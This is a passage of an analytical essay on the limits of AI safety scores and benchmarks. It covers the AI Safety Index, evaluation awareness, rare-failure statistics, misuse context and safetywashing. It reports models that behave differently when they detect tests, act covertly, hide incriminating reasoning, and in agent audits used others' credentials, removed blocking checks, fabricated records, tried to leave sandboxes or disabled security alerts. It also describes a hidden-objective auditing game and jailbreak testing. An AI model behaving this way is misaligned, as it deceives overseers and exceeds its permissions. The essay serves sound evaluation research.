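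Safety culture has no indicator of its own in the Index, but two indicators address it indirectly. One covers how companies govern risk, including whether they establish a safety-oriented culture, and the other covers whether employees feel able to report problems. Reviewers still have to judge both from written evidence.

The Institute also can't verify most of what companies tell it, and has to assume that their official reports are true. It says it is difficult to distinguish a company with poor practices from one that discloses little about good ones. A company can therefore improve its grade by writing up existing work. This may help outsiders examine the work, but it doesn't make anything safer by itself.

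Some indicators are very easy to satisfy. For example, a company gets credit for completing the Institute's own survey and for signing voluntary commitments. Alibaba Cloud, DeepSeek, Mistral and Z.ai have no published safety framework, the document in which a company explains how it will identify and limit serious risks. According to the Institute, all four still got some credit in the Safety Frameworks domain for signing relevant commitments, which one reviewer dismissed as "generic". The gain was small, since DeepSeek and Mistral still received an F in that domain. Alibaba Cloud and Z.ai, which also got a little credit for having dedicated safety teams, received a D-.

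The Index also contains a counterexample to the critics' argument. One indicator covers human uplift trials, which are controlled experiments on how much an AI model increases people's ability to cause harm. These trials are expensive, and no company ran one for the flagship model the Institute examined. The Institute included the indicator anyway, and a reviewer criticised the whole industry for the gap. A publisher can therefore draw attention to difficult work that nobody is doing, as long as outsiders can tell whether a company has done it.

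The same problem affects the Institute's evidence on harm. It says some harms are often hard to quantify or attribute to a company, including psychosis and self-harm associated with AI, the erosion of users' independent thinking, effects on education and concentration of power. It says its reliance on benchmarks and documented incidents probably understates the extent of harm, and it advises readers to treat benchmark results as a floor. Readers can easily miss that advice when a newspaper prints only the overall grade.

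### Research that ends in a better question

Conceptual research on AI safety is perhaps the hardest work to score. It often aims to find out what the problem is. A successful project may show that a popular approach can't work, or replace a vague worry with a question that others can study. Neither result changes how a model performs on a test, and it may take years to learn whether the new question was a good one.

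The researcher John Wentworth made a well-known version of this complaint in *The Field of AI Alignment* in December 2024. Alignment is the problem of making AI systems pursue the goals people intend. Wentworth compares the field to a drunk man who lost his keys in a park but looks under a streetlight because he can see there. He claims most researchers work on easy problems instead of the ones most likely to decide whether humanity survives.

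His explanation begins with two imaginary newcomers. Alice studies how to get an AI system to reveal what it knows, even if someone or something has tampered with the sensors people use to check it. After a few months she understands why the problem is hard, correctly concludes that she is making no progress, and moves to another subject. Bob studies debate, a method in which AI systems argue against each other to help a human judge. He produces small but tangible results, so he continues and funders keep supporting him. Over time the field fills with people like Bob, whether or not his problem matters.

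Selection among researchers is only part of the explanation. A third newcomer, Carol, starts on Alice's problem and briefly considers whether anyone could solve it without trustworthy sensors. She can't see where to start, so she goes back to something easier. Wentworth thinks people who do this always find a justification afterwards, such as the easier version being a useful first step. He also suggests that a company will adopt whichever theory of AI risk is most compatible with building powerful systems quickly.

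Wentworth mostly assumes his main claim and links to other writing for the detailed arguments. He doesn't count research projects, and he concedes that under his selection model the easy problems could be the right ones. He therefore explains how a field could become too narrow, but doesn't show that AI safety has.

Other researchers objected that Wentworth's criticism was too broad. An organiser of ILIAD, a conference Wentworth had praised as an exception, shared some of his concerns but found blanket dismissals of mainstream research silly. The organiser thought that work on debate was vitally important, and that demonstrations of dangerous behaviour probably influenced policy more than deep theory did. Another researcher compared interpretability, the study of a model's internal workings, to language models at the time of GPT-2, an early OpenAI system from 2019. Nobody could be sure then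 whether generating amusing stories was a step towards general intelligence or a curiosity, and interpretability might likewise succeed or turn out to be a dead end.

If experts can't agree on which research is important and which is only easy, a publisher can't build a reliable indicator of important research, and critics can't easily show that a score has drawn people away from it. The mechanism Wentworth describes also doesn't depend on a published score, because tangible results are enough to keep Bob in work. Getting rid of summary scores would leave the pressure to produce such results in place, although a score that counted them would add to it.

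### What a list of papers can show

The AI Safety Index does try to cover research. One of its indicators tracks whether companies publish work relevant to extreme risks, including interpretability and methods for supervising very capable systems. The Institute starts from a list kept by AILabWatch.org, a project that follows AI companies' safety practices, and adds newer papers and companies the list doesn't cover. A second indicator covers the funding, mentoring and model access that companies give outside researchers.

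A list of a company's papers is useful because it shows which subjects its researchers have worked on and that the company was willing to publish the results. Outsiders can check the methods and build on them. If a large company has published almost nothing on controlling advanced systems, readers have a good reason to ask what it is doing instead.

But the list doesn't show how much effort the company made, because one paper can take a month or several years. It also doesn't show whether the company uses the findings in its products. It leaves out work that a company keeps secret, sometimes for good reason, since a detailed account of a safeguard can help people get round it. It would also leave out Alice's careful investigation, which ended without a paper. If a publisher simply counted papers, a company could improve its position by splitting one finding into three papers.

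The Institute reduces some of these problems by giving the list to expert reviewers, who can judge the quality of the work. Their comments show that they did more than count. One argued at length that interpretability is inadequate as a main safety strategy because "detection is not prevention".

Publications still affected the grades. Reviewers found that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind had "no explicit safety strategy" for controlling systems that match or exceed human abilities. According to the Institute, these companies scored above the rest in Existential Safety only because of their stronger records of research and support for outside researchers. None of the three got more than a D+, while the other six companies failed. On the Index's scale, getting a D+ instead of an F adds only about 0.2 points to an overall score, and the reviewers clearly didn't regard a long list of papers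 as a substitute for a plan.

The tests also depend on work that brings little recognition. Eriksson and colleagues describe research linking the poor documentation of benchmark datasets to the low status of this work among machine learning researchers, who give more credit for developing models. People who carefully check whether a set of prompts represents a real danger may therefore get less credit than people whose model does well on those prompts.

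### Security, safety culture and readiness for incidents

Security is hard to score because nothing visible happens when it works. If a company knows of no theft of its model weights, its defences may be excellent, or nobody skilled may have tried, or a thief may have succeeded without anyone noticing. Spending figures would help a little, but a company can spend a great deal on poor protection. Companies also have a good reason to keep the details private, because a precise description would help attackers. Promises are easier to score. Reviewers credited Google DeepMind, for instance, for basing the security levels in its published framework on work by RAND, an American research organisation. This is evidence of a sensible plan, but it doesn't show how well the company protects its weights.

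Safety culture means roughly how people behave when safety is inconvenient. In a company with a good culture, an engineer who finds a problem the day before a launch reports it, and managers are willing to delay. The documents a company publishes may look the same whether its culture is good or bad. When grading Meta, the Index's reviewers considered its whistleblowing policy reasonable, but thought the company had undermined it by enforcing a non-disparagement agreement, a contract that stops someone from criticising a company, and by suppressing dissent in other ways. They knew about this because there was outside evidence of a conflict, but there may be no conflict to find in a company where employees are too worried to speak at all.

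Readiness for incidents includes knowing who can shut a system down, whether that person will answer the phone at night, and whether staff have practised. The Index has indicators for companies' commitments to report serious incidents and for how they responded to past ones. On the second, reviewers credited Alibaba Cloud because they thought it had "properly addressed" an incident in which its AI acted without permission. A past response is useful evidence about the next one, but it exists only for companies that have had an incident and made it public, so a well-prepared company with no incidents can't provide this evidence.

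A publisher could add indicators for these subjects, such as whether a company has a security certificate, an annual staff survey or a written emergency plan. Each would reward a document that a company can produce without improving much else. The indicators might still be worth having, since a company with no emergency plan is probably unprepared. The danger is that readers will treat the document as proof of the practice, and managers will do no more once they have it.

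### Unmeasured work can also hide failure

Defenders of measurement reasonably reply that if nobody can measure a kind of work, nobody can tell when it is going badly. A team might spend five years on foundational questions and produce nothing because the questions are hard, because it chose them badly, or because it isn't very good. Outsiders can't tell these cases apart. A company can also claim to have an excellent safety culture because no one can check.

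In Wentworth's own story, Alice might continue without making progress until funders "correctly" notice that she has no results and stop paying her. If funders ignored results, they would keep paying some people who are close to a breakthrough and many who aren't. The multitask model has the same weakness, since a fixed wage works well only if people do worthwhile work without being rewarded for results.

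Campbell still supported measurement by governments. He wanted more experiments on social programmes, and he thought achievement tests could be good indicators when teachers were aiming at general competence. He advised studying how people discover corruption and building those methods into institutions as protections. An outside evaluator had exposed the teaching to the test in Texarkana, and the teachers' union in Seattle acted as a watchdog in a later experiment. He also noted a common hope that several imperfect indicators would be harder to corrupt than one, but acknowledged that another scholar doubted it.

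Interpretability is a good example of research that people have managed to test. Its researchers often produce plausible accounts of what is happening inside a model, but it can be hard to tell whether those accounts help anyone find a real problem. In 2025, Samuel Marks and colleagues at Anthropic tried to find out with a blind auditing game, described in *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives*. They trained a language model to have a hidden objective, which was to please the automated system that rates answers during training, including by exploiting that system's errors. They then asked four teams who didn't know the objective to investigate the model.

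Three of the four teams found the model's hidden objective, using methods that included interpretability, attempts to provoke revealing behaviour and searches of the training data. The fourth team, which could exchange messages with the model but had no access to its weights or training data, failed. The game gave researchers a known answer to check their conclusions against, which they had previously lacked. A team that produced an impressive analysis but missed the objective would clearly have failed.

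The result is encouraging, but four teams and one model are a small sample. The successful teams had the training data as well as the weights, so their success doesn't show how much interpretability contributed by itself. The designers chose what to hide, and a flaw that develops by accident may be harder to find or may not resemble a single objective. The game also doesn't test whether anyone can repair a model once they know what is wrong with it.

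Similar tests could cover some of the other neglected work. A company can hire skilled attackers to try to steal its model weights, or stage a surprise emergency and time how long staff take to shut a system down. As in the auditing game, someone creates a problem on purpose to see whether the people responsible can deal with it. A public score could use the results only if companies released them, and they would have reason to release only the good ones. An outside body could reduce this bias by choosing the attackers and publishing a simple result without the details.

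Safety culture is harder to score. An anonymous staff survey is the obvious measure, but Campbell expected that if a survey had political consequences, people would campaign to influence the answers. Employees who own shares in their company would have a similar reason to give flattering answers if the results affected a public grade.

The reply hardly applies to foundational research. An auditing game works because its designers already know the answer, but no one knows the answer in advance when a researcher is still looking for the right question. Experts can judge whether the work is careful, original and likely to matter, but such judgements differ widely, as the dispute over Wentworth's essay shows.

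A new test can even put the work that remains unmeasured at a greater disadvantage. If good auditing games led publishers to include interpretability in their scores, foundational research would compete with two rewarded activities instead of one. Holmstrom and Milgrom find that an employer should put the tasks that are easiest to measure into one job and the hardest into another, then offer strong rewards only in the first. A laboratory could apply this by judging its testing team by results and giving its theorists secure long-term salaries.

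Separate jobs are not enough if both teams depend on the same budget, because executives who want a better grade can still move money and people from one to the other. Foundational research would be better protected if its money came from a funder that ignored the scores. Wentworth reaches a similar conclusion. He wants to recruit people with roughly the technical skill of a physics PhD and have them form a community mostly separate from the existing field, with its own venues, where progress on the hardest problems would earn recognition.

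## Safety properties that fixed tests capture poorly

Security, safety culture and theoretical research are hard to score because they concern what people do inside a company. By contrast, anyone with access to a model can test its behaviour by sending it questions and reading the answers. But a benchmark only records how the model answered one set of questions in one setting. It can miss a danger that depends on whether the prompt looks like a test, on who is asking, or on what happens over billions of other queries or years of use.

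### Behaviour that changes under observation

Evaluation awareness is a model's recognition that someone is testing it. A model that recognises a test may behave better than usual because it expects a grade, or worse because it thinks nothing real is at stake. Either way, its score no longer shows how it treats real users.

Models can often tell tests from real use. In *EvalDetectBench*, Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues (2026) gave 12 models 746 recorded interactions, 413 from tests and 333 from real use. They asked each model up to five questions about every record, such as whether the user wanted a useful result or wanted to assess the model. A model's score was how often it rated a random test as more test-like than a random real interaction, so guessing would give 0.5 and perfect recognition 1. The models scored between 0.76 and 0.89, and the newest model from each of Anthropic, OpenAI and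 Google did better than its predecessors. *Chinese AI models are learning to detect safety tests* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Chinese models such as Kimi K2.6 and DeepSeek V4 Pro can also recognise tests.

Because the experiment's questions are directly about testing, the results show what models can recognise, but not what they notice unprompted or whether they act on it. The results also depend on the models answering honestly.

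Developers often count how often a model mentions a test in its written reasoning. Li and colleagues cite Anthropic's finding that this rate rose from 20% to 80% during the training of Claude Sonnet 4.5. They treat such figures as a minimum, since a model may recognise a test without saying so. Anthropic says its Mythos 5 model has significant evaluation awareness that is "not always verbalized". The count may also become less reliable. According to OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), Astra controls its written reasoning better than the previous model and is less likely to include incriminating information there.

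Anthropic therefore also examines models' internal states. An investigator with tools for reading those states reviews each transcript from an automated audit of the model's behaviour, and a judge scores the transcript from 1 to 10. A score of 6 or more means that the model's awareness of a test seems connected to a specific choice it made. The blog post *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) reports that 43% of transcripts scored 6 or more for Mythos 5.2, compared with 36% for Opus 5.5, 35% for Mythos 5.1 and 32% for Opus 5. OpenAI gives no comparable figure but reports a similar trend, with GPT-6.2 Astra showing more signs of evaluation awareness than GPT-6 Astra (quoted in Zvi Mowshowitz, *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, 2026).

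Cheema complains that Anthropic gives almost no estimate of how awareness of being tested changes Mythos 5.2's behaviour, so readers can't correct the audit results for it. Suppose, as a made-up example, that a model misbehaves in 1% of the tests it recognises and 5% of those it doesn't. If it recognises 43% of tests, it misbehaves in about 3.3% of them. If its successor recognises 90% but is otherwise identical, the figure falls to 1.4%. The successor looks more than twice as safe, but both models misbehave 5% of the time with real users, when neither suspects a test.

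In September 2025, OpenAI and Apollo Research, an organisation that tests models for deception, reported on an attempt to train models not to act covertly. After the training, the models acted covertly much less often in tests, but they also mentioned more often that they might be in a test. Further experiments showed that this awareness made covert actions rarer, so the researchers couldn't rule out that it explained part of the improvement.

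A later OpenAI study found a gap in the opposite direction. Infobae's *OpenAI admitió que sus modelos de IA detectan cuándo los evalúan* (2026) reports that Joy Hsu and Sam Arnesen compared how well six models respected warnings in a test and in similar real tasks in Codex, OpenAI's programming tool. The models mentioned a test in 57.0% to 83.7% of the test runs but only 4.6% to 23.5% of the real tasks. Yet all six did worse in the test, by 10.2 to 37.4 percentage points.

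The models' guesses about the test's purpose may explain the result. When they correctly inferred that it was about respecting warnings, they succeeded 61.3% of the time. When they thought it was about resisting malicious instructions planted in the material, they succeeded only 22.8%, perhaps because they took the genuine warning for a trick. The score therefore partly measured how well the models guessed what the testers wanted. Hsu and Arnesen caution that they could only roughly match tests to real tasks and that six models are a small sample.

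Other research has found that recognising a test has little effect on what a model does. *Evaluation Awareness Beyond English* (2026) cites one study in which only five of 25 models complied with requests at rates that differed by more than 1% between conditions, and another in which models' stated awareness of being tested had a limited effect on their behaviour. The results differ so much between models and tests that nobody can apply a standard correction to a benchmark score.

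Researchers can alter the signals inside a model that represent awareness and run the test again. Li and colleagues cite several experiments in which this changed safety-relevant behaviour. Outsiders can't run such experiments on most commercial models because they have no access to the internals.

Developers can also make tests more realistic, for example by building them from anonymised real conversations. OpenAI warns that models may still detect inconsistencies in the simulated replies of software tools, and that a setting realistic enough for one generation of models may not be for the next. A fixed benchmark is especially vulnerable because its items stay the same while models improve. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) reports at least one case in which an outside evaluator declined to give an assessment of a leading model because the model's frequent remarks about being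 tested made the results unreliable.

### Rare but severe failures

Some failures, such as giving someone working instructions for a nerve agent, are serious even if they happen once in a million answers. Showing with 95% confidence that the failure rate is below one in a million takes about three million independent, randomly sampled tests with no failures.

Suppose a model fails with probability p on each query, independently of the others. The chance that it passes n queries in a row is (1 − p)ⁿ. To rule out this failure rate with 95% confidence, a tester needs enough queries that a perfect result would have only a 5% chance of happening by luck:

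(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

Taking natural logarithms of both sides gives n × ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05, which is about −3. When p is small, ln(1 − p) is very close to −p, so:

n ≈ 3 ÷ p

By the statistical rule of three, a tester needs about 3 million queries without a failure to rule out a failure rate of one in a million. If one failure occurs, the tester needs about 4.7 million.

A service that answers a billion queries a day would fail about 1,000 times a day if its failure rate were one in a million. To average one failure a day, it would need a rate of one in a billion. Demonstrating that rate would take 3 billion trials without a failure, which is three days of the service's entire traffic.

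These figures apply to a test that samples real queries at random, but a safety benchmark consists mostly of harmful requests. Suppose one real query in a thousand is a harmful request of the kind tested, so the service receives a million of them a day. The table shows how many failures could still occur after a perfect test result.

| Queries passed without a failure | Failure rate still possible | Failures a day at that rate |
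|---|---|---|
| 400, the size of HarmBench | 0.75% | 7,500 |
| 1,000, one AILuminate category | 0.3% | 3,000 |
| 12,000, the official AILuminate test in one language | 0.025% | 250 |
| 3,000,000 | 0.0001% | 1 |

Repeating a fixed test doesn't show how a model would respond to prompts outside it. Running each of HarmBench's 400 prompts 7,500 times, for example, would produce 3 million answers, but all to the same 400 prompts. Even if an automated judge wrongly flagged only one safe answer in a thousand, people would also have about 3,000 false alarms to check.

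In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (2025), Jones, Tong and colleagues, mostly at Anthropic, tried to get more information from small samples by estimating how likely each query was to produce a harmful answer, even if the model usually refused it. One way to do this is to repeat the same query many times. In most of their experiments, they instead calculated the probability that the model would write one particular harmful sentence, which takes less compute.

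They found that the risk from the worst query grows in a fairly predictable way as the number of queries increases:

−log Q(n) = C ÷ nᵏ

Q(n) is the probability of a harmful answer to the riskiest query that a tester would expect to find among n queries. The researchers fit the constants C and k to the ten riskiest queries in a small test, then use the formula to predict the risk in a larger group of queries.

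Suppose the worst of 100 queries produces a harmful answer one time in 10⁶, and the worst of 1,000 does so one time in 10⁴. The exponent has fallen by a third, from 6 to 4. If it falls by a third with each further tenfold increase in queries, the worst of 10,000 will produce a harmful answer about one time in 460, and the worst of 100,000 about one time in 60. A developer could predict a serious problem this way even if no answer in the original test was harmful.

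Jones and colleagues tested the method on requests for instructions for 10 dangerous chemicals and 9 biological substances. They used 100 to 1,000 queries to predict the worst case among 10,000 to 90,000. The forecasts fell within a factor of ten of the true probability 72% of the time. They were too low 34% of the time, compared with 72% for a simpler statistical method. But the average error was about a factor of 50, so some forecasts must have been far off.

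The researchers never extrapolated to more than a thousand times the number of queries they started with. From 1,000 queries, that reaches a million, while a large service answers about a billion a day. They think the method would work at greater scales but haven't shown it. They also assumed that future queries would resemble the test queries, and that attackers wouldn't change their approach after seeing how the model responded.

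OpenAI covers part of this gap by testing Astra against automated attackers that read each answer and adjust their next message. It reports how often the model resists every attack in a series of a given length, which is stricter than an average over single attempts. If each attempt had an independent 1% chance of success, an attacker who tried 100 times would have a 63% chance of succeeding at least once. The reported rate still depends on how good the automated attackers are, and human attackers may find methods that the automated ones miss.

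### Harm that depends on use and context

Testing more queries doesn't help when the same answer is harmless for one person and dangerous for another. *AI safety is not a model property* (Narayanan and Kapoor, 2024) argues that a model often lacks the information needed to recognise misuse.

Phishing, in which criminals use deceptive emails to steal passwords or install harmful software, is their simplest example. A phishing email may mention an urgent deadline and ask the reader to open an attachment, as many honest emails do. The harmful part is the attachment, which the model has no access to, so the only way to make a model refuse to write phishing emails is to make it refuse to write emails at all.

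Narayanan and Kapoor apply the same reasoning to biological weapons. An attacker would have to get materials, grow cells in a laboratory without becoming infected, and spread the result. Most questions about these steps are general biology questions. Similarly, a propagandist could ask a model for accurate summaries of news stories and add the misleading context later. They cite research which found that true but misleading posts on social media did 50 times as much to increase vaccine hesitancy as false ones.

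*Access Controls Will Solve the Dual-Use Dilemma* (2025) points out that if a developer judges requests only by their content, its model will refuse some legitimate users and help some attackers, wherever the developer draws the line. For example, GPT-5.5's poor virology result on the Risk Index would matter a great deal if anyone could ask those questions anonymously, and much less if OpenAI answered them only for verified laboratories, but the score would be the same in both cases.

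*Upstream and Downstream AI Safety* (McDermid, Jia and Habli, 2025) contrasts traditional safety engineering with research on the safety of advanced AI. Engineers assess a self-driving car for particular roads, speed limits and weather, whereas research on advanced AI usually considers what a model might do apart from any application.

Narayanan and Kapoor limit their claim mainly to misuse, and say it applies less strongly to problems such as bias and accidents. They also accept that some content, such as sexual images of children, is harmful however it is used, and that models should refuse to produce it. They see some use in model tests, but want defences such as email scanners to provide most of the protection against misuse.

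Cullen's *AI Safety is Sometimes a Model Property* (2024) replies that some safety measures make sense at the level of the model and others at the level of the product or its use, and that blanket statements excluding either are unhelpful. This reply is most convincing when the problem starts with the model. For example, an AI agent, a model that can take actions on a computer, might delete files that nobody asked it to delete, without a malicious user hiding their purpose. OpenAI calls the alignment of its models "the primary lever" for preventing such behaviour and treats monitoring as an additional layer.

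The reply has also become stronger as models have become more capable. Narayanan and Kapoor's examples assume that a person does the hardest parts of an attack. OpenAI says that GPT-6 Astra, with the right tools and access, can find unknown security flaws and develop exploits for them across many well-protected systems without a person guiding each step. A test that reveals this ability is important however a customer uses the model. Narayanan and Kapoor partly anticipated such cases. They wanted testers to measure what new things attackers could do with a model, so that defenders would have a warning, instead of asking whether someone could misuse it, since the answer is always yes.

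The disagreement is therefore mostly about how much of safety a model test covers. A test can show that a model can break into computers, or that it misbehaves without a user prompting it to, but not whether an ordinary-looking email is part of a fraud.

Some newer tests include more context. OpenAI uses conversations about self-harm and violence in which the user's intent is clear only from the whole exchange. It also runs these tests with a safeguard that combines warning signs from several conversations. The tests improve on single prompts but still leave out what happens outside the chat. Investigators who review an account after suspected misuse may be able to examine hundreds of queries and the finished attack, which is why Narayanan and Kapoor think that detecting misuse afterwards is much easier than building a model that refuses the right requests.

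Other common tests deliberately leave out context. OpenAI measures resistance to jailbreaks without the additional filters in its products, so the results describe the model and not the service that customers use. Leaving out the filters makes the model easier to study, but a buyer needs to know how well the whole product works.

### Harm that builds up slowly

Unlike the harms in the examples so far, some harms come from thousands of exchanges that are each acceptable. A student who gets a correct explanation from a chatbot every evening may gradually lose the habit of working problems out. A lonely person may come to rely on a chatbot that never says anything inappropriate. Benchmarks score each answer or conversation separately, so both chatbots could get excellent results.

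The student's case shows why the Future of Life Institute finds such harms hard to quantify, attribute or compare across companies. Lost skill has no agreed unit. The student probably uses several chatbots, and also has teachers, friends and a phone, so the loss is hard to trace to one company's product. Companies also have different customers, so a product popular with struggling students might be linked to worse outcomes than a less carefully designed product used mainly by accountants.

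The Institute plans to cover more of these harms in later editions. Until then, a harm with no indicator has a formal weight of zero in the Index, however serious it is.

OpenAI has a partial measure of dependence. Under its policies, models shouldn't encourage exclusive or dependency-forming relationships, and it tests whether models follow stricter rules on emotional reliance with users under 18. Astra did better on this test than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI built the test from difficult cases and warns that the results don't show how often problems occur in normal use. A teenager could also become dependent on a chatbot that follows the policy perfectly, because the test measures only whether the model's answers comply.

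Measuring dependence itself would mean following people over time. Researchers could give one group of volunteers access to a chatbot and another group none, then compare the groups' wellbeing months later. To measure lost skills, they could test both groups without the chatbot. Such a study might take a year, and the company would probably have replaced the model by then.

Serious effects may also be too rare for an ordinary-sized study to detect. If one in 10,000 users of a service became severely dependent, a service with 100 million users would harm 10,000 people. A trial that gave 1,000 people access would have about a 90% chance of finding no such case. Even if it found one, the researchers would have to show that the person wouldn't have become unwell anyway.

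Concentration of power is even further from what benchmarks measure. It depends on who owns the most capable systems, who can afford them and what governments do with them. The AI Safety Index's indicators for military use and for companies' involvement in AI regulation provide relevant evidence, but they describe how individual companies behave. The harm could come from the combined effect of many companies and governments, each acting within the rules.

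### Failures nobody has foreseen

In one case OpenAI disclosed, a user told an AI agent not to send messages on Slack, a workplace chat service. The agent concluded that the instruction also applied to notifications from a monitoring system, and turned off security alerts. It is easy to write a test for this now, but few people would have thought of it beforehand, and a benchmark can contain only the failures its designers thought of.

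Developers use other AI systems to search for unfamiliar failures. OpenAI gives auditing agents large amounts of computing power to look for bad behaviour, according to Infobae. The agents found models that had used other people's credentials to finish a task, removed checks that were blocking their progress and fabricated records without telling the user. Some models had tried to leave an isolated computing environment to recover lost data.

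An open-ended search for failures can find problems that no one put on a list, but its results are hard to turn into a score because they are examples of failure rather than a failure rate. A company that searches harder will probably find more problems, so a simple count would give it a worse score for being thorough. If a search finds nothing, the model may be safe or the auditor may be weak. OpenAI accepts in its system card that "the absence of observed failures does not establish reliability across settings".

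An automated auditor also has to recognise bad behaviour. *Construct validity of Claude Opus 4.8's system card*, a critique of Anthropic's methods, notes that most of the models judging Opus 4.8 came from the same family. Their agreement may reflect shared assumptions, and they could all miss the same problem.

OpenAI also tests whether its protections work against attacks that a model hasn't practised on. Half of each fixed set of jailbreak prompts comes from an automated attacker that OpenAI didn't use to produce training data. If a model resisted only the attacker used in training, that would show it had learned to recognise certain tricks. A good result on both halves is more reassuring, but OpenAI chose both attackers, and a real attacker may try something that neither would.

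### What better tests could fix

More money, better access and cleverer design could fill some of these gaps. Others would remain, because a fixed test uses items written in advance and scores what the model does with them. The table separates the two kinds of gap.

| Property | Unmeasured for now | Beyond any fixed test |
|---|---|---|
| Behaviour under observation | How much evaluation awareness changes the results of current models | Whether a future model that recognises the test will behave the same way in use |
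| Rare failures | Very low failure rates on a known mix of queries | Failure rates after users and attackers change what they ask |
| Harm that depends on context | How well a whole product, including its account checks, handles realistic cases | The intent behind a request that looks identical to an innocent one |
| Slow harm | Whether a model's answers tend to encourage dependence in long conversations | Skills that users lose over several years, or who gains power |
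| Unforeseen failures | How well safeguards work against unfamiliar versions of known attacks | A kind of failure that nobody thought to include |

Much of what a fixed test misses can be studied in other ways. Researchers can follow users for years, investigators can examine suspicious accounts, and auditors can keep searching for problems after a model's release. But these methods produce results at different times, cover different groups of people and take different amounts of effort, so their results are much harder to turn into a fair ranking. *EvalSafetyGap* (Ulurmak and Kurban, 2026), a review of 373 studies of AI evaluation and safety, recommends keeping different kinds of evidence separate. It proposes reporting a model's capabilities, its behaviour under attack and its developer's disclosures individually instead of combining them into a single safety score.

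## Do safety scores measure safety?

Reporting each risk separately only helps if each score measures the risk it is named after. Researchers usually check this by comparing how different tests rank the same models. Two benchmarks that measure the same property should rank models in a similar order, and a safety benchmark that measures more than general ability should rank them differently than a mathematics or medicine exam does.

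The usual way to compare two rankings is Spearman's rank correlation. It is 1 when two tests rank the models in the same order, −1 when the orders are opposite, and close to 0 when they are unrelated.

### Safety and general capability

*Safetywashing* (Ren, Basart and colleagues, 2024) started much of the current debate by asking whether safety benchmarks mostly reward models for being more capable. The term "safetywashing" refers to presenting gains in capability as gains in safety. A company could do this unintentionally by training a larger model and reporting that its safety scores had gone up.

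They needed a single measure of capability to compare with the safety scores, and they built it in five steps:

1. They collected each model's scores on 12 capability benchmarks, such as GSM8K (school mathematics) and MedQA (medical exam questions). The main results cover 26 chat models.
2. They rescaled every benchmark to have an average of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, so that no benchmark counted for more just because its scores were more spread out.
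3. They used principal component analysis, which finds the set of weights that makes the models' weighted totals differ as much as possible. This is the capability component. With only two benchmarks that tend to rise and fall together, each would get a weight of 0.71.
4. They calculated each model's weighted total, its capability score. In the two-benchmark case, a model one standard deviation above average on both would score 1.41.
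5. They reversed any safety measure on which lower was better, then calculated the rank correlation between the models' capability scores and their scores on each safety benchmark.

The capability component accounted for about 71% of the variation in the chat models' results on 12 capability benchmarks, so one number summarised those results fairly well. Ren and colleagues treated correlations below 0.40 as low. For comparison, the mathematics sections of the SAT and the ACT, two American college entrance exams, have a correlation of about 0.82.

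| Safety benchmark | What it tests | Correlation with capability |
|---|---|---|
| ETHICS | Recognising everyday moral norms | 0.82 |
| TruthfulQA | Avoiding common misconceptions | 0.81 |
| MT-Bench | Giving answers that people prefer | 0.79 |
| Discrim-Eval | Treating groups equally in decisions such as loans | 0.33 |
| HarmBench with automated jailbreaks | Resisting rewritten harmful requests | −0.43 |
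| MACHIAVELLI | Behaving ethically in text-based games | −0.50 |
| Sycophancy | Not just repeating the user's opinion | −0.67 |
| WMDP, biosecurity | Lacking knowledge useful for biological weapons | −0.88 |

Ren and colleagues concluded that around half of the safety benchmarks they examined largely tracked general capability. That share depends on what counts as a safety benchmark. They included GPQA, a science exam, and QuALITY, a reading test. Researchers use both in experiments on supervising very capable models, but few people would read either as a safety score. The finding also applies less to the summary scores now in use, because HELM Safety includes HarmBench and the Risk Index includes MACHIAVELLI, and scores on those two benchmarks did not rise with capability.

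A score can be correct even if it correlates highly with capability. More capable models may repeat fewer misconceptions, and a buyer who wants accurate answers can use TruthfulQA to choose a model. But the score is misleading as evidence of a developer's safety work, because it would probably have risen without that work. A low correlation doesn't prove that a test is good, since random scores would also have one.

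Strong negative correlations also need careful interpretation. A model's capability score predicts its WMDP result almost as well as it predicts anything else, but more capable models do worse. This makes WMDP a poor tool for safetywashing, but a weak model can do well because it lacks hazardous knowledge, even if it has no safeguards.

The formula can matter as much as the questions. Calibration is how well a model's stated confidence matches its accuracy, and a common measure of it, the Brier score, is the sum of two parts:

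Brier score = calibration error + refinement

The Brier score combines a calibration error and a refinement term, and lower is better for both. The calibration error is the average squared gap between confidence and accuracy, while the refinement term depends on how often the model is right. A model that answers 60% of questions correctly and always gives 60% confidence is perfectly calibrated, but its Brier score is 0.24. A model that answers 95% correctly and always gives 100% confidence is overconfident, yet its Brier score is 0.05. Across chat models, Ren and colleagues found a correlation of 0.96 between the Brier score and accuracy on the same exam, but only 0.20 between accuracy and a measure based on calibration error alone.

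The models in this study, including Llama 2, Llama 3 and Mixtral, are now far out of date, and the correlations may differ for current systems. Ren and colleagues suspected that some older tests of resistance to misleading text had once measured something distinct from general capability but came to track it as models improved. They recommended measuring the correlations again as training methods change.

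### Benchmarks that share a label

In a larger study with newer models, *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure*, Desai, Truong and colleagues (2026) ran 53 models on 56 benchmarks, 39 of them for safety. They compared the safety benchmarks with one another as well as with capability. They grouped the benchmarks under labels such as refusal, bias and privacy, based on what each benchmark's designers said it measured.

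Their approach comes from a 1959 paper by the psychologists Donald Campbell, who also formulated Campbell's law, and Donald Fiske. Tests of the same property should agree even if they use different methods (convergent validity), and tests of different properties should agree less (discriminant validity).

Desai and colleagues first dropped four benchmarks that were saturated and four on which models lost marks mainly for answering in the wrong format. In one of the latter, 47 models scored zero on 52 questions whose correct answers had two words, because the instructions called for one-word answers.

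In the remaining 48, capability benchmarks with the same label consistently ranked models in similar orders, but safety benchmarks often didn't. For refusal, bias and unsafe content detection, correlations between pairs of benchmarks varied widely, and many were close to zero or negative. A developer could therefore look good or bad at "refusal" depending on which refusal benchmark a publisher chose.

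The individual answers showed a similar but smaller difference. Desai and colleagues tested whether assuming a separate ability for each of two benchmarks predicted a model's answers better than assuming a single shared ability. They compared the predictions using AUC, the chance that a method rates a randomly chosen correct answer as more likely to be correct than a randomly chosen wrong one. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect prediction gives 1.

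| Pair of benchmarks | Average gain in AUC from assuming two abilities |
|---|---|
| Both test the same capability | 0.012 |
| Both test the same safety property | 0.032 |
| One tests refusal and the other over-refusal | 0.062 |

Models that did well at refusing harmful requests tended to do badly on over-refusal, which means turning down harmless ones, so these benchmarks measure two sides of a trade-off. HELM Safety averages benchmarks of both. A developer that makes its model more cautious may gain points on HarmBench and lose them on XSTest, with little change in the average.

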